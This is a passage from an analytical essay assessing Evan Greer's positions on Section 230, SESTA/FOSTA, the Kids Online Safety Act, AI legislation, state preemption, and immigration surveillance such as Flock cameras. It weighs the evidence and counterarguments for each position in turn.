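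There is strong evidence that platforms then deleted lawful material, as we would expect from the first step of Greer's argument. Craigslist removed all its personal ads and openly blamed the law, Reddit closed several forums, and dozens of sites shut down or moved abroad. Sex workers also lost shared lists of violent clients.

It is harder to say whether the law helped fight trafficking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offense only once, partly because charges such as racketeering and money laundering already worked. The FBI had seized Backpage days before Trump signed the law. The auditors also found that sites had moved overseas, where investigators had more trouble getting evidence. The report shows that the new offense was of little use to prosecutors, but it can't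 show how many traffickers the law deterred because nobody has counted them.

The Daily Beast essay also asserts that the law "got people killed". The best-known survey of sex workers, by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf for the collective Hacking//Hustling in 2020, makes serious harm plausible. Of 98 people who answered online, 72% reported more economic insecurity and about a third reported more violence from clients. The researchers also surveyed 38 people who worked mostly on the street. But the respondents were volunteers reached by Hacking//Hustling, a campaigning group that also signed the January 2021 letter, and there was no comparison group. The loss of Backpage came in the same week as the law, so respondents could hardly separate the effects of the two. A survey like this can show what kinds of harm people suffered and how, but not how common those harms were among all sex workers,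 let alone how many people died.

On deaths, people usually cite a study of Craigslist by the economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp. Craigslist opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times, so they could compare murders before and after. They estimated that the section cut the number of women murdered by 10% to 17%. Other researchers dispute the link, and the figure looks too large, since known sex workers are a small share of murdered women. Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010, eight years before SESTA/FOSTA. If the estimate is right, online advertising can make sex work safer, but we would still have to guess how many people died because of the 2018 law.

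Greer's demand for a study therefore seems better founded than the claim about deaths. The bill would direct the health department to examine sex workers' safety and the Justice Department to examine whether the law reduced trafficking. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden reintroduced it in 2022, and Congress has not passed it.

### The people who can't sue

In *Understanding Section 230 with Evan Greer*, an episode of the podcast There Are No Girls on the Internet, Greer explained why they defend the law. The podcast also interviewed Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer for victims of online abuse who thinks companies of any size should be held responsible for the harm they cause.

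Goldberg's client Matthew Herrick had an ex-boyfriend who impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace, some expecting to act out a rape fantasy. Herrick complained to Grindr dozens of times. When he sued the company, the courts dismissed nearly all of his case under Section 230. Herrick knew who was tormenting him, but suing or prosecuting an ex-boyfriend takes months, and Grindr could have blocked the man sooner. Grindr was not a tech giant, and neither an antitrust case nor a privacy law would have helped Herrick much.

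Goldberg had more success against Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats and had matched an 11-year-old girl with a man who went on to abuse her. In 2022 a judge let the lawsuit proceed because it challenged Omegle's own design of the matching system. Omegle settled and shut down the next year. Greer could cite this as proof that lawsuits force small sites to close, while Goldberg would presumably say that Omegle deserved to close. They disagree about whether a small company should stay open if it can't afford to make its product safe, which evidence about Facebook can't settle.

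The legal scholar Olivier Sylvain challenges Greer's claim about marginalized people. In *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, Sylvain (2019) points out that defamation, fraud and consumer protection laws usually hold people responsible for spreading someone else's unlawful information, but courts have excused powerful platforms from that duty. In a later article in the Yale Law Journal, Sylvain adds that platforms have helped to spread bigotry and discrimination, citing reports that Facebook's ad system kept job ads from women. So the people Greer wants to protect might themselves want to sue platforms.

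Greer's side has a fair reply when lawful speech causes the harm, because plaintiffs would lose even without Section 230. Its reply is weaker in Herrick's case, because his tormentor was breaking the law. Some reformers have looked for a middle position. Tech Policy Press' *End the Algorithm*, for instance, would protect platforms that let users decide what they see, but not those that decide for them. The Daily Beast essay had already rejected exceptions for algorithms because of their cost. But the proposed rule would put most of the risk on the practice Greer criticizes at Facebook, so it deserves a fuller answer.

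### Privacy and antitrust instead

Greer wants a federal privacy law "strong enough to effectively end the surveillance-driven business model" of the big platforms. Kate Ruane, then at the ACLU, explained at Fight for the Future's press conference in March 2021 that if companies can collect less data about people, disinformation campaigns have less data to target people with. The most attractive feature of Greer's plan is that it would regulate data collection rather than posts, so platforms would have no new reason to delete anything. Congress came closest to passing such a law in 2022, when a House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor.

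Greer also wants tougher enforcement of antitrust law. Opponents of new antitrust bills sometimes argued that the bills would hurt minorities, and in May 2022 Greer accused them in Vice of using trans people as cover for monopolies. Greer makes the same kind of argument against changing Section 230, which is a good reason to judge such claims by how a bill would work rather than by which group they invoke.

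Lawmakers don't necessarily see these as alternatives to ending Section 230. Senators Chuck Grassley, Amy Klobuchar and Dick Durbin backed a platform competition bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). All three also sponsor a bill to repeal Section 230.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Greer has opposed KOSA, a US bill on the duties of online platforms towards minors, since at least December 2022. The Senate version would impose a "duty of care", requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors. Greer objects for nearly the same reason as with Section 230: a platform that fears punishment for harming children will remove whatever an official might call harmful, and some officials would call transgender content harmful.

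Greer made the harshest version of this criticism in late 2025 in *With KOSA, Elizabeth Warren is Betraying the Trans Youth*, an op-ed written with the writer Janus Rose for the newsletter Erin in the Morning. Greer and Rose complained that Warren had "ghosted" Massachusetts LGBTQ groups that asked for a meeting, then co-sponsored KOSA again. They found this especially odd because Warren also sponsored the study of SESTA/FOSTA. They warned that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), now under Trump's control, could censor anything it thought might make children "anxious" or "depressed". As evidence of intent, they cited an FTC workshop directed against transgender healthcare and remarks by the bill's Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn.

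Techdirt's *Senator Elizabeth Warren Supports Bill To Silence LGBTQ+ Voices* quotes Blackburn on the need to protect children "from the transgender [sic] in our culture". Blackburn's office replied that she had been discussing two separate issues. The bill's text gives supporters a better answer. The 2025 version applied the duty to design features, covered anxiety and depression only as diagnosable disorders linked to compulsive use, and barred enforcement based on the viewpoint of users' speech. So the op-ed exaggerates what the FTC could lawfully do, though it may not exaggerate how nervous companies would respond.

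Supporters also point to children who have died. Blackburn (2024), in *I've seen too much heartbreak*, describes a 17-year-old in Tennessee who took a Xanax pill laced with fentanyl that he had probably bought through Snapchat. A duty to make drug dealing harder has nothing to do with transgender teenagers, and Greer and Rose don't discuss cases like this. But they say that "doing nothing is not an option" and propose privacy, antitrust and "algorithmic justice" laws instead.

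LGBTQ groups have split over KOSA. In early 2024 the bill's sponsors removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care and left enforcement to the FTC. Several groups then dropped their opposition, including GLAAD, where Greer sits on the advisory board. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, still opposed the bill because it thought a vague duty would still push websites to check ages and restrict lawful speech. The enforcement change had reassured GLAAD, but after Trump returned to office, leaving enforcement to the FTC became one of Greer's main objections.

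### The bills in late 2026

KOSA passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but did not pass the House. This year the House passed its own version as part of the KIDS Act package, by 267 votes to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The House version left out the duty of care, and the Senate sponsors declared it "dead", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). The EFF objected to the package even without the duty of care, and McKinney's *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (2026) urged the Senate to reject it as an attempt to control web browsing and private messages.

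On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the version with the duty of care by voice vote, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026). The bill had 75 cosponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. But the two chambers still had to agree on a text, and CT Mirror (2026) noted that Congress had few working weeks left. KOSA had not become law by mid-November.

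Repeal of Section 230 is further away. The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham and nine other senators introduced last December, would end the law two years after the bill's enactment. The nine include KOSA's two lead sponsors, Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. The bill was still in committee this summer. When Medill News Service covered its chances there, Blumenthal responded that he would like a vote on KOSA.

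In March, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable under consumer protection law, and Senator Durbin responded by calling for the repeal of Section 230, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). The verdicts arguably support Greer's opposition to repeal, since the plaintiffs won while Section 230 was in force.

A narrower change may come sooner. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on November 17 that senators had attached a bill by Durbin and Josh Hawley to the annual defense bill. Their bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. The word "recklessly" matters most for Greer's argument, because a small platform that can't check everything may not know what a jury will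 call reckless. Durbin retires in January, when every bill Congress hasn't passed will expire.

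## Press comments on AI legislation and government surveillance

Greer's comments on AI also cover software that never sees a face. In 2021 Greer was worried about software that would listen to people.

### Guessing a listener's mood

At the start of that year, Spotify secured the voice-analysis patent that Greer later campaigned against. According to Engadget, the system would recommend music based on what it inferred about a listener. Cooke (2021) noted in *Artists back campaign against Spotify’s emotion tracking patent* that it would also consider the user's surroundings.

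On April 2, the digital rights group Access Now (2021) asked Spotify to abandon the technology, which the group called "always-on". It argued that many of the scientific doubts about reading emotions from faces apply equally to voices. In May Greer said it was not enough for Spotify to say it had no plans to use the technology, and that the company had to "commit to killing this plan entirely". This is a better standard than the one Greer applied in 2019, when Greer declared victory after music festivals said they had "no plans" to scan faces.

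Greer called it "racist, transphobic, and just plain creepy" to infer someone's taste from an accent or their gender from a voice, as Fight for the Future reported, but gave little argument for this. That November, Access Now argued in a letter to Spotify's biggest investors that software can't infer gender without discriminating against trans and non-binary people and anyone else who doesn't fit a stereotype. That seems right about gender. Choosing a song by accent would also rely on a stereotype, but a bad recommendation does far less harm than a false arrest. The stronger objection is to a music app that keeps listening to work out how its users feel.

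The campaign also had to be careful about what it asked for, because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. If Spotify had given the patent up, any competitor could have used the method. Access Now's *Coalition Letter to Spotify* (2021) raised a different concern, that Spotify could profit from another company deploying the tool. The letter asked Spotify to promise never to use or license the technology. That promise would have kept the invention out of use until the patent expired.

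Greer added that Spotify should concentrate on paying artists fairly. They also called an album *Spotify is Surveillance*, according to GBH's *Evan Greer (she/they)*.

### Copyright and the AI Day of Action

The AI Day of Action on October 2, 2023, was mainly about artists' pay. Fight for the Future organized it with a musicians' union and four other groups, including the Freelancers Union. Lia Holland, not Greer, argued for it on Fight for the Future's behalf.

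The organizers wanted Congress to deny large corporations copyright in works with significant AI-made elements. When a film studio employs a writer, the studio usually owns the script from the start. If it could not own a script that AI had largely written, anyone could copy it, and the studio would have less reason to replace the writer. "If a corporation wants to replace human artists with AI, they simply shouldn't benefit," Holland argued in the announcement by Fight for the Future (2023).

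The US Copyright Office already refused to register works that a machine had produced without creative input from a person. Holland told The Art Newspaper that studios planned to get around this by having AI write a script and then paying a writer less to clean it up, which Holland called "human-washing". But in March of that year the office had said that copyright in such a mixed work covers only the human's contribution, so a studio that tried this might own less of its script than it expected. The proposed law would go further and take away the whole copyright. Congress would have to define "significant", which is hard when a film might use AI for one background or half its dialogue.

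The demand suits a group that began by fighting a copyright bill, because it is meant to help artists by narrowing copyright instead of extending it.

### The Schumer roadmap

On May 15, 2024, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators from both parties published a plan for AI legislation. According to Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (*US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024), the 31-page document followed nine "AI Insight Forums". More than 150 experts from industry, universities and civil society took part in the forums.

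The same day, Greer said the plan "reads like it was written by Sam Altman and Big Tech lobbyists". Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In Fight for the Future's *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024), Greer called the plan "pathetic" on discrimination and civil rights and found almost nothing meaningful in it on policing, immigration or workers' rights. Greer also complained that it did not seriously discuss open source AI (models that anyone can download and run), and took this as a sign of bias toward the biggest companies. Tech Brew (2024) printed only the line about discrimination and civil rights.

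Greer was right that the document contained few rules. The senators did not propose specific legislation. They asked committees to prioritize matters such as protecting children from AI and testing self-driving cars, and to consider banning some uses, such as social scoring, according to The Washington Times (2024). Robert Weissman, the president of the consumer group Public Citizen, made a similar criticism more politely. He said in *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act* that the senators had done "a good job of highlighting key issues" but had mostly not endorsed specific solutions.

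Greer was less fair in accusing the senators of pouring taxes into "military, defense, and private sector profiteering". The senators' largest request, at least $32 billion a year, was for non-defense research at agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024).

Schumer presented the plan as the start of a process. In a speech published by Senate Democrats, he listed bias and job displacement among the risks and said committees were getting involved, "which is what we want". One committee was voting that day on three bipartisan bills about AI and elections. He later urged committee chairs to produce bills to curb harmful bias, counter deepfakes and protect workers, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

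Greer also claimed that Clearview AI, Microsoft and Amazon had got "far more air time" in the process than human rights groups and policy experts. The forums were closed to the press, so outsiders can't easily check this. Miller and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that IBM's chief executive praised the result, which fits Greer's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Many others were unhappy with the result too. Within a week, the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates had published a "shadow report" drawing on a decade of research into AI's harms.

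"This roadmap leads to a dead end," Greer predicted. A year later, Congress had passed "virtually no substantive regulation of AI", according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. By then, House Republicans were trying to stop states from regulating AI.

### Whether states may write their own rules

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws into the federal budget bill, with a narrow exemption for criminal law. Senator Ted Cruz then introduced a version without that exemption (Center for American Progress, 2025). At the end of June, he and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the period to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness (Axios, 2025). Child safety advocates objected loudly, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium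 (Time, 2025).

Fight for the Future opposes this kind of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In a December 2025 statement about children's safety bills, senior policy counsel Matt Lane said the group was "strongly against preemption when it comes to defending human rights" (Fight for the Future, 2025). The reference to human rights matters because Greer defends Section 230 partly for overriding state laws too. The group apparently objects to preemption when it removes protections, not in every case. Greer's own AI statement of September 2026 asks Congress to act but doesn't mention state laws.

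The best argument for a single federal standard is that the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted there, because developers usually offer the same model in every state and training a separate one for each would be far too expensive. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, testified at a House hearing whose title contrasted a national strategy with "Californication". His testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), urged Congress to act promptly. Other supporters argued that national security and US competitiveness depended on uniform rules, according to The Decoder. Fifty sets of rules would also weigh most on small developers, who can't afford the lawyers they would need. Greer's side should take this point seriously, because Greer makes much the same argument about small websites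 and Section 230.

The Brennan Center replies that when Congress overrode state rules on aviation or medical devices, it replaced them with federal rules. In 2025 it had almost no federal AI rules to offer. Supporters answered that the moratorium spared "generally applicable" laws, such as those on civil rights and deceptive business practices, as the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* explains. But the June deal spared these laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate" burden on AI. More than 130 organizations objected that many recent state laws burden AI systems by design, because they were written to deal with those systems. Their statement is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

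The reply is a good argument against the 2025 moratorium but not against a federal law with serious rules. The Center for American Progress seems to accept this, since it asks that any preemption come with enforceable federal protections. Some opponents were less flexible. "Bluntly, there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium," a coalition told President Trump that July in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The choice mattered in practice because New York and California were then considering safety laws for the most advanced models, which they have since enacted.

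Trump then tried to use federal agencies instead. In December 2025 he issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make states that have them ineligible for certain broadband money. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that the department had published neither its evaluation nor the funding notice by June 2026. The delay also held up the FCC, which was supposed to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models once the evaluation was out.

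### Immigration agents and license plate cameras

The final budget law left out the AI moratorium but greatly increased spending on immigration enforcement. In January 2026, Fight for the Future and 48 other organizations asked Congress to block any Homeland Security funding bill that included money for ICE. Failing that, they wanted a complete moratorium on ICE's purchase and use of surveillance technology, including drones, spyware, facial recognition and license plate readers. Fight for the Future's *Defund ICE Surveillance now!* (2026) lists only organizations as signatories and doesn't quote Greer.

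The signers wrote that ICE had received $170 billion, but that is roughly what the 2025 law provided for all immigration and border enforcement. ICE's share was about $75 billion. The law made the money available for several years, so ICE could have kept spending it even if Congress had blocked the new bill. The moratorium, the signers' second choice, would have dealt with the surveillance more directly.

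Greer warned in 2019 that technologies used at the border "inevitably end up in our major cities", in a campaign release carried by Common Dreams (2019). License plate readers have spread in the opposite direction, as cities bought them for local policing and immigration agents now use the data. Flock cameras record a car's plate, make, model and color, and police can search a national network of these records. Michigan Public (2026) reports that police credit the cameras with finding stolen cars and helping to locate the body of the suspect in the Brown University shooting.

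Flock, whose network now has well over 100,000 cameras, has no contract with Homeland Security and says that cities control how they share their data. But immigration agents can ask a local officer to run a search for them. Wilkins (2026) reported on November 28 in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* that the ACLU's Chad Marlow had described thousands of such lookups, including some where the officer had typed "LOL" as the reason.

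A city acting alone can therefore only partly limit this surveillance. If it turns off outside sharing, its own officers can still run searches for ICE. Some cities have dropped Flock, which stops it from collecting new data on their streets, but their residents' cars still pass cameras in the next town. This is a good reason to want a federal limit as well, though cities can act before there is one.

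### The danger from advanced AI

Greer's comments on Spotify and the Schumer plan were about discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. In September 2026, Greer also addressed catastrophic risk. The heads of several leading AI companies had just stepped up their warnings about their own technology and called for a "pause" in its development. Greer replied on September 14 in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

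Greer thought the companies' leaders could not be trusted to regulate themselves but should be believed when they called their products dangerous. Whether people use AI to kill each other or "AI agent swarms do immense harm", Greer said, unregulated AI is "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". Here "if not" probably means "and perhaps even" rather than "though not", since it follows a mention of killing and swarms. So Greer takes the possibility of a threat to humanity seriously but is more definite about the threat to rights. In the statement, Greer didn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is or explain how it would happen.

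In 2019 Greer dismissed Amazon's interest in facial recognition rules as a lobbying tactic. This time Greer accepted the companies' warning but not their claim to know the best policy, and wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected. That is sensible, because a pause could protect whichever company was ahead when the pause began.

Greer also wanted strict regulation that would not undermine open source models or entrench the largest players. This is consistent as a policy on corporate power, since a small company can build on a free model instead of renting one from a large company. It is harder to reconcile with the fear of catastrophe, because once a developer has released a model for download, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall it. Supporters of open source reply that outsiders can inspect such models for flaws,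 and that leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies is also dangerous. But if swarms of AI agents could do immense harm, a strict law would probably have to restrict the release of at least the most capable open models, and Greer doesn't say which models it should restrict.
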